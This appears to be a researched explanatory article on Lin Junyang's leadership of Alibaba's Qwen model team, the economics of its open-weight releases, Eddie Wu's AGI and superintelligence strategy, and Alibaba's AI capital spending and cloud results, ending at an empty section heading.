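# Lin Junyang, the Qwen team and Alibaba's AI strategy under Eddie Wu

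## Who is Lin Junyang, and what was Qwen meant to do for Alibaba?

Lin Junyang (also Junyang Lin or Justin Lin, born in 1993) is an AI researcher who led the technical work on Qwen until he resigned in March 2026. He now runs his own company, Pragmatik Labs. Qwen (Tongyi Qianwen in Chinese) is the family of AI models that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing group, has released since 2023. Qwen is also the name of the team that builds the models and, since November 2025, of a consumer app.

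Alibaba let anyone download most Qwen models for free. It kept doing so while its chief executive, Eddie Wu, committed the group to spending more than RMB 380 billion (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure. The free models were meant to bring developers and companies to Alibaba's cloud, where they would pay. People inside the company came to doubt that the models did this well enough.

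### From linguistics to Qwen

Lin holds a master's degree in linguistics and applied linguistics from Peking University. Caixin's *In Profile* (2026) lists his first degree as English, while City News Service, a Shanghai news site, lists it as computer science. In 2019 he went straight from university to DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research institute. His early work there included KOBE, a system that wrote personalised product descriptions for Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. According to AI Engineer's *Junyang Lin*, a conference biography, KOBE combined a product's attributes with information about the audience and knowledge from outside sources.

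Shopping also shaped the larger models. *M6* (Lin, Men and colleagues, 2021) presented a model that learned from 292 gigabytes of Chinese text and 1.9 terabytes of images together, and tested it on tasks such as describing products, answering questions about pictures and composing poems. Zhou Jingren, later Lin's superior, was a co-author. In an interview with the Chinese outlet LatePost, available in English as Pandaily's *The Mind Behind Qwen3*, Zhou traced the interest in images to his time in charge of Taobao's search and recommendations. He said that to understand a product properly, a system has to take in its pictures, description, reviews and click data at once.

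The largest version of M6 in the 2021 paper had 100 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and most of them were in 1,024 sub-networks called experts. A small gating network sends each token (the unit of text a model reads or writes) to only a few experts, so most parameters go unused for any given token, which reduces the computation needed. Zhou told LatePost that by the end of that year Alibaba had released an M6 with a trillion parameters, also built from experts. The largest open Qwen3 model, which Alibaba released in April 2025, has the same design and uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token.

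Two smaller projects followed in 2022. *OFA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which Lin co-authored, used one model without separate components for separate tasks. The model receives a written instruction and produces a sequence of tokens, whether the answer is a caption, an image or the position of an object. It gives positions as corner coordinates, which are tokens in the same vocabulary as words. *Chinese CLIP* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2022), with Lin as a joint first author, trained five models, with 77 million to 958 million parameters, to match images with Chinese text. Both groups published their code and models, and Lin later kept both projects pinned to his profile on the code-sharing site GitHub, next to Qwen2.5. Qwen took the same approach as Chinese CLIP on a much larger scale, offering one model in many sizes, free to download.

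Sources disagree about when Lin took charge of Qwen. Caixin and City News Service say late 2022, when Alibaba moved DAMO's language and vision teams into its cloud business to form a new lab, Tongyi Lab. Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, a translation of reporting by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, also gives 2022, but says Lin took over after the previous head, Zhou Chang, left. That is hard to reconcile with Caixin, which dates Zhou's move to ByteDance to 2024. Finviz's *Alibaba Shock* says Lin joined the Qwen team only in April 2023, the month Alibaba introduced the model. The dates may refer to different events, since the team was already building large models before the public had heard of Qwen. In 2025, at 32, Lin became the youngest person at Alibaba to reach P10, one of its highest technical ranks.

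### Qwen's place in Alibaba

Wu is chief executive of both Alibaba Group and Alibaba Cloud, the business that rents out computing power and sells access to AI models. Zhou Jingren, who came from Microsoft in 2015, was Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer and head of Tongyi Lab, which included Lin's team, as TechNode (2026) reported when Lin left. So Lin reported to Wu through Zhou, and Qwen was part of the business whose sales its models were meant to raise.

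Lin was the public face of the free releases, but the policy was not his alone. Pandaily's interview introduces Zhou Jingren as the main decision-maker on opening the models, and insiders told Caixin the same. Former team members told 36Kr that leaders including Zhou Chang and Lin also did much to push for the early commitment and carry it out. These accounts are broadly consistent if Zhou Jingren made the decision and the others argued for it and implemented it.

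The team was small. In early 2026 its core had slightly more than 100 people, Cheng reports, and the Qwen family had grown by more than 400 open models since 2023. (Each size counts as a model, and Qwen3 alone added eight in one day.) ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly had close to 2,000 people in Seed, its foundational model team. That comparison overstates the gap a little, because Tongyi Lab had other teams working on image, video and speech models, which brought Alibaba's total to a few hundred. ByteDance still had several times as many. Qwen insiders told 36Kr that a shortage of compute, the processing power needed to train and run models, had long slowed their work.

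### How a free model could earn money

A company that has trained a model can publish its parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download and run it. This is called an open-weight model, though Alibaba and the press usually say "open source". The company can instead keep the weights private and sell access to the model, which is then called closed. Customers send text to the company's servers through a programming interface (API) and usually pay by the token, so the company earns money whenever they use the model. An open-weight model brings in no money by itself, so its owner has to earn it by selling something else.

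Alibaba's free models are meant to bring customers to its cloud business. Developers first pick up a model because it is free and comes in a size that suits them. Zhou matched Qwen3's sizes to uses: 4 billion parameters for phones, 8 billion for personal computers and cars, and 32 billion for companies that want to deploy a model widely. He said a firm can try the model in its business without hesitation because it is free. Developers then report faults and build their own versions, and Cheng describes how such feedback reached Qwen early and went into the next round of training. A better model attracts more firms, and some of them move from experiments to running it in their daily operations. They then need servers, and some buy computing or related services from Alibaba Cloud.

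Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, said at a summit in Dubai in early 2026 that the company makes money because people are "training, developing and running inference for their models on our infrastructure" (Alibaba, *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI*, 2026). Inference means running a finished model. Tsai contrasted Alibaba with firms that only develop models and so struggle to earn anything from open ones. *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), the Qwen team's first paper, gave a different reason for open access. It accompanied models of 1.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Its conclusion expressed the hope that open access would foster collaboration and new research, and did not mention cloud sales.

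Alibaba never relied on open models alone. In January 2025 it began a line of larger models under the name Max and kept their weights closed. Qwen3-Max, a model with about a trillion parameters released later that year, was also closed, though some press reports have called it open. The mistake probably goes back to April 2025, when Alibaba said that all its Qwen3 models were open source (Fortune, 2025). This was true of the eight models then on offer, but Qwen3-Max had not yet been released. The first Max model with downloadable weights was Qwen3.8-Max, in August 2026, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Every Max model of Lin's time was therefore closed, so when Tsai told the Dubai audience that "our Qwen model is open source", this was true of most of the family but not of its strongest models. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan,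 2026) reports that the newest flagship is closed again and that customers can reach it only through Alibaba's own services.

### One customer's choice

A firm using Qwen4-Max to answer customer emails would pay $2,400 a month if the model read one billion tokens, at $1.50 per million, and wrote 200 million, at $4.50 per million. A smaller model might be good enough. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from August 2026 with 27 billion parameters, can run on consumer-grade hardware, and its Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use without a fee.

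| What the firm does | Whom it pays | What Alibaba earns |
|---|---|---|
| Uses Qwen4-Max through Alibaba's API | Alibaba, by the token | $2,400 a month |
| Runs Qwen3.8-27B on servers rented from Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba, for computing | The rent |
| Runs Qwen3.8-27B on its own machines | Suppliers of hardware and electricity | Nothing |
| Runs Qwen3.8-27B on a rival's cloud | The rival | Nothing |
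| Uses the open Qwen3.8-Max through another hosting company | The hosting company | Nothing, unless the host is large enough to need a licence from Alibaba |

The rent in the second row would be the same if the firm ran a competitor's open model on those servers. People who download Qwen don't have to use Alibaba's cloud, so Alibaba gains from giving the model away only if starting with Qwen makes them more likely to become cloud customers.

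Licence terms can recover some of what Alibaba loses in the last row. A company that sells access to Qwen3.8-Max, or builds an AI work assistant on it, must obtain a separate licence once its revenue passes $50 million in any twelve months, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. The rule looks well aimed because few customers can run a model of 2.4 trillion parameters themselves, so the main threat to Alibaba's sales comes from hosting companies that offer the same model for less. At Alibaba's launch price for Qwen3.8-Max, the firm in the example would pay $3,200 a month, and any host that charged less could take the sale. Alibaba also held back some features from the downloadable version, which handles only text and accepts shorter prompts than the paid one.

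### The dispute over returns

These terms date from after Lin's departure. While he led the team, it released its open models without them, and the lost sales worried some of his colleagues. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead*, which translates reporting by LatePost, reports that some inside Alibaba questioned whether open models were an efficient way to make money, because a customer who can download Qwen has less reason to pay for it through Alibaba's API. The comparison with ByteDance added to these doubts, since it kept its models closed and its cloud business, Volcano Engine, was competing aggressively with Alibaba Cloud. Analysts made the same criticism in *Qwen AI Head Quits, Taking Alibaba's Top AI Staff Departures to Three* (Zhang, 2026).

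This evidence is weak because the doubters are anonymous and none of them gives a figure for the lost sales. Ngai and Leung (2026), in *China isn’t trying to beat the U.S. at AI*, also note that Chinese companies are reluctant to pay for software and often build their own, so many firms that used Qwen for free might never have bought tokens at any price.

Alibaba's conduct is better evidence that the worry carried weight. It began keeping its best models closed more than a year before Lin left, and went further afterwards. Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Max were closed, and the company started charging for its coding tool, Qwen Code. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* interprets these steps as a sign that Alibaba now wanted revenue from its top models more than wide use. A founder quoted by Ngai and Leung describes the practice as common among Chinese AI firms, which use open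 models as a "global hook" and release better closed ones later. On that view, Alibaba was using open models to attract users and closed ones to charge them, rather than abandoning open models.

In April 2025, LatePost asked Zhou whether Alibaba's openness risked losing it the business that closed models bring, and what arguments its leaders had had about it. He said there had been no heated arguments, and that keeping models closed was the greater risk because open technology at least catches up with closed technology and often overtakes it. He cited Spark, a free data-processing system that became an industry standard.

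It is hard to dispute that openness wins developers. Pandaily put Qwen's total downloads at 300 million in April 2025, including 250 million from the previous seven months. Alibaba reported more than a billion by February 2026 and more than three billion by August, along with over 300,000 models that other people had built from Qwen. These are mostly the company's own numbers, and downloads don't show how many people use the models. But Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, also described Qwen as one of the largest foundations of open AI. Well-known products depend on Qwen too. Geopolitechs names the coding tool Cursor, whose makers train their own versions of Qwen models.

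There is much less evidence linking those developers to Alibaba's income. Alizila's *AliViews* reproduces a February 2025 statement by Wu that more than 290,000 companies and developers had used Qwen through Bailian, the cloud platform where Alibaba sells access to its models. This shows that many users came to Alibaba's own service even though they could have downloaded a model, but not how much they paid or how many had started with a free one. Tsai based his case on cloud revenue growth, which was 34% in the September quarter of 2025, but that revenue includes money from customers who would have rented Alibaba's servers even without Qwen. Cheng says the financial value of open models is difficult to measure and points out that Meta spent billions of dollars on its open Llama models with little identifiable return in its accounts.

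## What did Eddie Wu promise, and what has Alibaba delivered?

In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest at least RMB 380 billion in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. In the 18 months from April 2025 to September 2026, its capital expenditure (money spent on lasting assets such as data centres and chips) was about RMB 244 billion, more than the RMB 190 billion that an even pace would require. Wu's other promise is much harder to check. He predicted that AI would surpass people and improve itself, and that Alibaba would supply much of the computing power.

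### The pledge and the goal of AGI

On 20 February 2025, Wu told investors that Alibaba would spend more over the next three years on infrastructure, on AI models and applications, and on using AI in existing businesses such as shopping (Alibaba, 2025). He said infrastructure spending would exceed that of the past decade. Four days later, Alibaba (2025) pledged RMB 380 billion for infrastructure. Wu also promised to "substantially increase" research spending on models, but gave no amount. The RMB 380 billion was therefore not a budget for Lin's team, although the team needed some of the compute it would pay for.

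Wu told analysts on the earnings call that "our first and foremost goal is to pursue AGI", or artificial general intelligence, according to the English transcript in Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. On the call, he defined AGI as AI that can replace or achieve 80% of human capabilities. He said that pay for mental and physical work makes up about half of world GDP, so AGI could influence or even replace half of the world economy. That figure is at best a very loose upper limit on what Alibaba could earn from AI. If machines did the same work for less, total spending on it would fall, and Alibaba would have to share what remained with everyone else selling AI.

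Wu was more concrete about how Alibaba would earn money in the meantime. A JPMorgan analyst suggested that free models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had shifted profits from models to computing power. Wu replied that the differences between models were narrowing, including those between open and closed ones, and that all of them needed a cloud to run on. He compared AI to electricity and Alibaba's cloud to the power grid, and expected clouds to generate 95% of all tokens. If Alibaba can keep its servers busy running any company's models, its investment is safer but depends less on Qwen.

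### The three stages to superintelligence

Wu went further seven months later, in a speech on 24 September 2025 at the Apsara Conference, Alibaba Cloud's annual event in Hangzhou (Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* has the full text in English). He now described AGI as a system with human-like general cognitive abilities, and considered it inevitable but only a beginning. He said its purpose was to free people from 80% of routine work. In February he had applied the 80% to human capabilities, so the figure is better read as a slogan than as a measurement. He expected AGI to be followed by artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would surpass human cognition, improve itself, and help with medicine, new materials, clean energy and even interstellar travel.

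He divided the path to ASI into three stages:

1. **Learning from humans.** The internet had put nearly all human knowledge into digital form. Models trained on it learned to converse, answer questions and reason in several steps.
2. **Assisting humans.** People set a goal, and the AI breaks it into steps, uses tools and acts. Wu placed the world of 2025 here. He thought the agents of the day (AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps) could mostly handle short, standardised tasks, and that better coding would let them take on longer ones, because an agent that can write software can build the tools it lacks.
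3. **Surpassing humans.** AI improves itself through repeated cycles of action and feedback.

Wu set two conditions for the third stage. First, AI needs raw data from the physical world. He argued that AI had advanced fastest in writing, mathematics and coding because people had expressed those fields fully in text, while in other fields it mostly had second-hand summaries. For instance, a carmaker planning next year's model relies on customer surveys and internal discussion. An AI with access to all the underlying data from the vehicles might design a better car.

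The second condition is self-learning. Models would build their own training infrastructure, improve the flow of data into it and redesign their own architecture. They would also learn from every interaction, adjusting their parameters as they worked. Wu gave no date for any of this.

### Why the forecast helps to sell cloud computing

The first of Wu's two business conclusions was that large models would become the next operating system, the layer between users, software and computing power. He predicted that people would program in ordinary language and that agents would replace much of today's commercial software. Qwen was to be the "Android" of this era, a reference to the phone operating system that Google lets manufacturers use for free. Wu said open models would create far more value than closed ones, but Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba launched the same day, was closed.

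His second conclusion was that a "Super AI Cloud" would be the next computer, and the world might have room for only five or six of them. He said Alibaba Cloud's data centres would use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, which is growth of about 26% a year. Computing capacity should grow faster, because newer chips do more work with the same power.

In the speech, Wu's forecasts of ASI and of only five or six surviving companies together make a case for building data centres early. If AI becomes more capable, people will give it more work. Wu imagined each person with dozens or hundreds of agents running around the clock, all consuming tokens. Few companies can afford the data centres needed to supply those tokens, so those that build early may keep the market, and those that wait risk being shut out.

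Most of this argument would hold without ASI, since useful agents, which belong to the second stage, would be enough to fill many servers. The commercial steps are weaker. Models may come to need much less computing for each task, and competition may push the price of a token down to little more than its cost. Wu also predicted that models would run on all kinds of devices, and dismissed calling them through an API as a primitive stage. Cloud providers would lose some business if much of the work moved to phones and cars.

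### Optimism, and how commentators read it

Wu dealt with risk in one short passage near the end. He asked how people would coexist with an intelligence beyond their own, and answered that Alibaba was optimistic. His example was a programmer who gives one instruction and finds a finished system the next morning. That example shows AI carrying out an order, so it has little bearing on his third stage, in which a system redesigns itself. Wu set out no safety plan. He did not mention tests that such a system would have to pass, limits on how it might change itself, or who could stop it.

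Commentators found it more interesting that a Chinese chief executive had given such a speech at all. Afra, in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, a guest column for the newsletter ChinaTalk, said it was the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted ASI. Chinese executives usually talked about practical uses, and many had avoided grand visions since regulators cracked down on the industry in 2020 and 2021. Wu, one of Alibaba's eighteen founders, rarely spoke in public. Afra saw the speech as a sign of a wider change of mood, but also reported that AI founders in Shenzhen, Shanghai and Beijing were still waiting for Silicon Valley's next breakthrough so they could follow it.

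ChinaTalk was more sceptical in its introduction to the column. It said Wu seemed sincere, but that investors' appetite for AI explained more, since Alibaba's shares had jumped on its cloud growth and its repeated spending pledge. The February call gives some support to both views. Wu had made AGI the company's first goal well before the shares jumped, so he did not invent the ambition in response. But he announced it to analysts while explaining why Alibaba was about to spend so much.

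### Self-improvement at Apsara 2026

At the September 2026 conference, Wu returned to the third stage and reported progress on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better version of itself, which can then do the same. He also said Alibaba planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, two to four times the size of Qwen3.8-Max.

In one reported experiment, Qwen3.8-Max worked on improvement for a month with almost no human involvement. It completed 33 effective iterations, and the score on the index from Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing firm, rose from 40 to 45.

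If the account is accurate, this is a real step towards Wu's second condition. A month of largely unsupervised research is far beyond the short, standardised tasks he had described a year before. It is still some way from the third stage, because improvement is recursive in the strong sense only if each better version is also better at making the next one. A rise from 40 to 45 could equally come from a single round of tuning whose gains soon run out. The score also doesn't show how far human researchers would have got with the same compute. And the experiment didn't address the first condition, raw data from the physical world.

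### How much Alibaba has spent

Alibaba reports capital expenditure every quarter. The count below starts in April 2025, the first full quarter after the pledge.

| Quarter ending | Capital expenditure, RMB billion |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 38.7 |
| September 2025 | about 31.5 |
| December 2025 | 29.0 |
| March 2026 | about 26.7 |
| June 2026 | 67.7 |
| September 2026 | 50.5 |
| **Total** | **about 244** |

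Two of these figures are estimates. The September 2025 figure is calculated from the 60% growth that Alibaba reported a year later. The March 2026 figure is Alibaba's operating cash flow minus its free cash flow, the cash left after investment. For December 2025, the same subtraction gives about RMB 4 billion less than the reported figure, so the March estimate could be off by a similar amount.

The total also includes spending outside AI and cloud infrastructure, though probably not much. In November 2025 Alibaba said it had put about RMB 120 billion into these over four quarters. Its overall capital expenditure in that period was roughly RMB 125 billion. If the proportion has stayed the same, about RMB 230 billion of the total counts towards the pledge, or about 60% of the amount pledged.

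Wu told analysts in February 2025 that spending would be more or less equal in each of the three years. First-year spending was RMB 126 billion, almost exactly a third of the RMB 380 billion pledge. It then jumped, reaching RMB 118.2 billion, or 31% of the pledge, in the June and September quarters of 2026 alone. Not all of this bought extra capacity. Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) attributed the rise partly to higher prices for chip components and the timing of purchases, as well as to additional CPUs (ordinary processors) for the agents it expected customers to run.

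To reach RMB 380 billion by March 2028, Alibaba needs to spend about RMB 23 billion a quarter, less than it has spent in any quarter so far. It will very probably keep the pledge as written. In November 2025, the company already thought it might exceed the plan, depending on supply and demand, according to Quartr's *Alibaba Group (BABA) Q2 2026 earnings summary*.

### What the spending has brought in

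Cloud revenue growth has risen since the pledge, from 13% a year when Wu spoke to analysts in February 2025 to 53% in the September quarter of 2026. Sales of AI-related products, which are part of that revenue, doubled in six months.

| RMB billion | March quarter 2026 | June quarter 2026 | September quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | 41.6 | 48.4 | 61.0 |
| AI-related product revenue | 9.0 | 12.4 | 17.9 |
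| Loss in AI labs and applications | Not reported separately | 13.9 | 10.5 |
| Free cash flow | −17.3 | −44.7 | −34.5 |

From June 2026 the cloud figures include T-Head, Alibaba's chip-design business, so the March figure is not quite comparable.

The models still lose a lot of money. AI labs and applications, the division that contains the model labs, the Qwen app and an office assistant, had sales of only RMB 4.4 billion in the September quarter. According to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026), its loss was triple the RMB 3.4 billion of a year earlier, and Alibaba blamed higher spending on AI and the cost of running the Qwen app. A free app costs more to run as more people use it, a problem the cloud business avoids because its customers pay.

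The cloud business made an adjusted operating profit of RMB 8.8 billion in the same quarter. Adding the two together cancels out whatever the cloud business charges Alibaba's own labs. The result is a loss of about RMB 1.7 billion, compared with a loss of RMB 8.2 billion in June. So the AI business as a whole was getting close to covering its running costs, but not the cost of the new data centres.

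Alibaba's free cash flow was negative from April 2025 to September 2026, when it paid out about RMB 126 billion more than it took in. AI was one cause, and heavy spending on fast delivery of meals and groceries was another. The company can afford this spending for some time. It held RMB 474.5 billion in cash and other liquid investments in June 2026, and in August it sold new shares for HK$80 billion to pay for AI. The quarter's net profit of RMB 64.4 billion, three times that of a year earlier, is a poor guide to the effect of this spending. According to 凤凰网's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026), interest and investment income was larger than the whole profit.

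饶 reports that Wu said AI computing capacity should earn back its cost within three years. It is too early to tell whether it will, because Alibaba spent nearly half of the money after March 2026 and some of the equipment may not be generating revenue yet.

### The targets Wu may lower

At Apsara 2026, Wu also set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. Two months later, on the 19 November earnings call, he said Alibaba might have to cut both that target and its capital spending plans, according to Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026).

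Wu's reason was that governments were changing their policies on computing power. Three days before the call, the US Department of Commerce had published new export controls. Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*, explains that companies now need a licence to sell advanced chips to data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Large data centres also need a licence to offer substantial computing power to Chinese customers. This affects Wu's plans abroad, because Alibaba had announced its first data centres in Brazil and more in Malaysia at the 2025 conference.

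Wu expected cloud revenue to grow by 30% to 45% in 2027, then by 50% or more once T-Head could supply enough chips in 2028. He kept the 2030 targets of $100 billion a year in cloud revenue from outside customers and a 20% profit margin. Slower growth could still be enough to reach the revenue target. Cloud revenue in the September quarter was $9.1 billion, or about $36 billion a year, and growth of 29% a year would raise that to $100 billion in four years. The required growth rate is somewhat higher, because the $36 billion includes sales to Alibaba's own businesses. The profit margin would also have to rise from about 14%.

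The effect on Qwen is less clear. Wu told analysts it was too early to know, but said T-Head's current chips could already train ultra-large models. Tencent faces the same rule, and its president, Martin Lau, was less optimistic about training, saying the next version of its Hunyuan model would now take longer. If Wu is right about the chips, Alibaba is limited by how many T-Head can supply, and Wu did not expect production to ramp up until 2027 or 2028.

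Wu said investment would peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and that cash flow should turn positive in the second half of 2028. This fits with a smaller long-term plan if most of the cuts come after 2028, or if the peak is lower than Alibaba had intended. Investors were already much less enthusiastic than in September 2025, and by the time of the call, Alibaba's shares had fallen about 43% since the start of the year.

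## What did Lin say his team was for?

Lin said his team was working towards a "generalist agent", a single system that could read, see, hear, write code and carry out tasks, first on computers and later in the physical world. He wanted it to help as many people as possible, and he explained Qwen's open releases mostly as a response to people who had asked for them. He said little in public about cloud revenue, but he spoke openly about how Alibaba's cloud customers influenced the team's research. He also complained that existing commitments used up most of the team's compute.

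### The generalist agent

In 2025, soon after the release of Qwen3, Lin told a software developers' conference that the team had "a dream of building a generalist model and generalist agent", according to the transcript in AI Engineer's *The Future of Qwen* (2025). One of his examples was a model tidying a computer desktop, where it chooses a tool, uses it, checks the result and continues until the files are in order. Lin wanted Qwen to do productive work like this rather than remain "a simple chatbot".

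He named four things the team would expand to get there. The first was pre-training, where he thought there was still much to gain, although he believed most people disagreed. The team had good data it had not yet used and other data it had not cleaned properly. The second was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The third was context, the amount of material a model can take in at once, because an agent that works for hours builds up a long record of its work. Lin wanted most Qwen models to handle at least a million tokens that year, then ten million, and eventually an unlimited number. The fourth was the range of inputs and outputs. He said seeing and hearing might not make a model more intelligent, but that an agent could hardly operate a computer without seeing the screen.

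Putting everything into one model could make it worse at some tasks. Qwen2.5-Omni, a small model that accepted text, images, video and sound and answered in text or speech, did well on audio and vision. Lin admitted that its performance on language and agent tasks had dropped, and hoped that better data and training would restore it. In January 2026 he said that models often got "dumber" when vision was added, but that the team's latest vision model was finally about as capable as the team's 235-billion-parameter language model.

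On 8 October 2025 Lin announced on X that he had set up a "small team for robotics and embodied AI" within Qwen, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba’s Qwen Technology Lead Sets Up In-House Robot AI Team* (2025). Embodied AI controls a machine that moves and acts. In the same post, quoted in TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen chief reveals new robotics and embodied AI team* (2025), Lin wrote that agents "should definitely step from the virtual world to the physical world". Alibaba launched its first Qwen models for robots in June 2026, three months after Lin left, and began testing them with selected cloud customers, according to Chen's *Alibaba unveils Qwen robot models to push AI beyond chatbots*.

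### Why Qwen released so many models

Lin gave his fullest account of the open releases on 10 January 2026 at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing hosted by Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu. In the abridged translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he says people often asked him why Qwen released its models at all, and that much of it had happened by chance.

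The team's first small model had 1.8 billion parameters. It was built for the team's own experiments, because running every test on a 7-billion-parameter model took too many resources. A junior colleague suggested releasing it, but Lin couldn't see why, since he considered it almost unusable. The colleague pointed out that many master's and doctoral students lacked the compute to experiment on the larger model, and that a smaller one would help them graduate on time. Phone makers then told the team that 7 billion parameters were too many and 1.8 billion too few, and asked for a model with 3 to 4 billion.

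In 2023 the Qwen team thought Chinese and English would be enough. Then Lin asked some Korean developers building a model called Solar why they hadn't started from Qwen, and they told him it didn't understand any Korean. Friends in Pakistan kept asking for Urdu. Qwen2.5 supported 29 languages, and Qwen3 supported 119 languages and dialects. Lin said African languages were still missing because the data was hard to collect. He added that anyone who wanted to help all of humanity had a long way to go, and that a team without that goal might do better not to start.

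These stories explain the choice of sizes and languages better than they explain why Alibaba paid for the work. Some of what Lin described was commercial, though. Phone makers are businesses, and in the same talk he linked the team's many lines of work to Alibaba Cloud, whose customers had very different needs.

He also valued the feedback that openness brought. People editing photographs reported that when a Qwen model removed a person from a picture, the rest of the image shifted slightly, which made the result useless for professional retouching. Lin said the team would never have thought of this problem, and that fixing it became the main aim of the model's next version.

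### "The model is the product"

At the panel that followed, the moderator asked whether start-ups or model companies would build the best general agents. Some successful agents, such as Manus, are applications built on other companies' models. Lin granted that a start-up with exceptional skill at building such applications might win, but he thought that "the model is the product".

Lin argued that people would give agents vague instructions and leave them to work for a long time, so the agents would have to decide for themselves what to do and learn along the way. He thought most of that ability had to come from the model, so building a better model would be much the same as building a better product, and researchers could act as their own product managers. A model company also had an advantage when something went wrong, because it could retrain the model. According to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation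 between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, a second translation of the panel, Lin said reinforcement learning had made such repairs much easier. Business customers used to supply poor data that needed a lot of cleaning and labelling, but now a set of queries and a little training could often fix the fault.

Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had become Tencent's chief AI scientist, saw the business market differently. He thought models and applications were increasingly being made by different companies, because few application companies could train a very strong model, and fitting one into a company's work took a lot of separate effort. In his experience, deploying the same model better could raise returns tenfold or even a hundredfold. If that is typical, a cloud company needs people who know its customers' work as much as it needs better models. Lin may have disagreed less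 than his slogan suggests, since he said he admired Anthropic, the maker of Claude, for how closely it worked with business customers.

Lin also thought computers were too simple an environment for agents in the long run, and used drug discovery as an example. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, had produced impressive results, but people still had to run the laboratory experiments that show whether a drug works. An agent that directed robots could run those experiments and learn from the results. Lin expected some screen-based work by agents within the year, and the more interesting combination of agents and robots over the next three to five years.

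### Scarce compute and a 20% chance

The moderator then asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin called this a dangerous question. He estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much compute, and said the way companies used it mattered too. He said OpenAI and others put a huge amount into research for the next generation of models. "For us", he said, "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute".

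He gave no figures, and "us" could mean either the Qwen team or Chinese AI companies. But Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, took it personally enough to say later in the panel that people like Lin needed more room for creative work. The remark also matches what Qwen insiders told 36Kr about their shortage of compute.

Lin thought being poor might have one benefit, because poor laboratories had to design their algorithms and infrastructure to work well together, while rich ones could waste chips on training runs that led nowhere. He also thought younger Chinese researchers were more willing to take risks. When the moderator pressed him for a number, he put the chance at 20% and called that "already very optimistic". Yao thought the chance was quite high.

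Much of the press gave a lower number. *Qwen boss says Chinese AI models have 'less than 20%' chance*, in Tom's Hardware, took its wording from Bloomberg. Liu's *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* quotes Lin as saying "Below 20 percent". Both English translations of the panel have 20%, though they may come from the same Chinese transcript. The difference is small, and someone who calls 20% very optimistic may well think the real chance is lower. Tom's Hardware also changed the question. The panel was asked which company would lead, but the article gave the chance that Chinese companies would overtake OpenAI and Anthropic "with fundamental breakthroughs". A company could take the lead without a fundamental breakthrough, for example by applying known methods better or more cheaply.

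Geopolitechs also includes an exchange that ChinaTalk's version leaves out. Asked whether the growing gap in compute frightened him, Lin said he could accept not being the best in the world if Qwen's models solved real problems and created value for society.

### Hybrid thinking and what customers wanted

Qwen3 shows how customers could change the team's research. Its main new feature in April 2025 was hybrid thinking, which combined two modes in one model. In thinking mode, the model works through a problem in text before it answers. In the other mode, often called instruct, it answers almost at once.

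Users could switch between the modes and set a thinking budget, the maximum number of tokens the model may spend on reasoning. A budget of 4,000 tokens, for example, would cut the model off halfway through a problem that needs 8,000. Lin told the developers' conference that on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, Qwen3 scored just over 40 with a very small budget and more than 80 with 32,000 tokens.

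On 26 March 2026, about three weeks after leaving, Lin published an essay, *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*. He wrote that many on the Qwen team had imagined a model that would decide for itself how long to think about each question, answering easy ones immediately and using far more computation on hard ones. But the Qwen3 that Alibaba released left much of that decision to the user.

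Combining the modes was hard mainly because of the data. In post-training, a model learns from examples and rewards, and the two modes needed opposite ones. A good instruct model is brief, fast and strict about format, while a good thinking model uses more tokens on difficult problems and explores several approaches. Lin wrote that carelessly mixing the data makes both modes worse: the thinking becomes bloated and indecisive, and the quick answers become less reliable and more expensive. He admitted that the team "did not get everything right" in balancing the two.

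Many of Alibaba's customers had little use for the combination anyway. They wanted cheap, fast and predictable answers for repetitive work such as rewriting text, labelling it or extracting facts from it. If a firm sorts a million emails by topic and each label takes ten tokens, the labels cost $45 at $4.50 per million tokens, the current price of Qwen4-Max's output. If the model also generates 500 thinking tokens for each email at the same price, the total rises to $2,295, though for most emails the label would probably be no better.

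The team split the modes again in its 2507 releases, named after July 2025. It published Instruct and Thinking versions, including a pair with 30 billion parameters and a pair with 235 billion. This let the team work on the data for each mode separately.

Lin doesn't say in his account whether customers or the technical difficulty mattered more. Customer demand alone did not force a split, since Anthropic and Zhipu offered combined models in the same year and DeepSeek later moved in that direction. Lin still thought a single model was the right idea, provided it could vary its effort smoothly instead of behaving like "two awkwardly stitched personalities".

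### Training a model together with its environment

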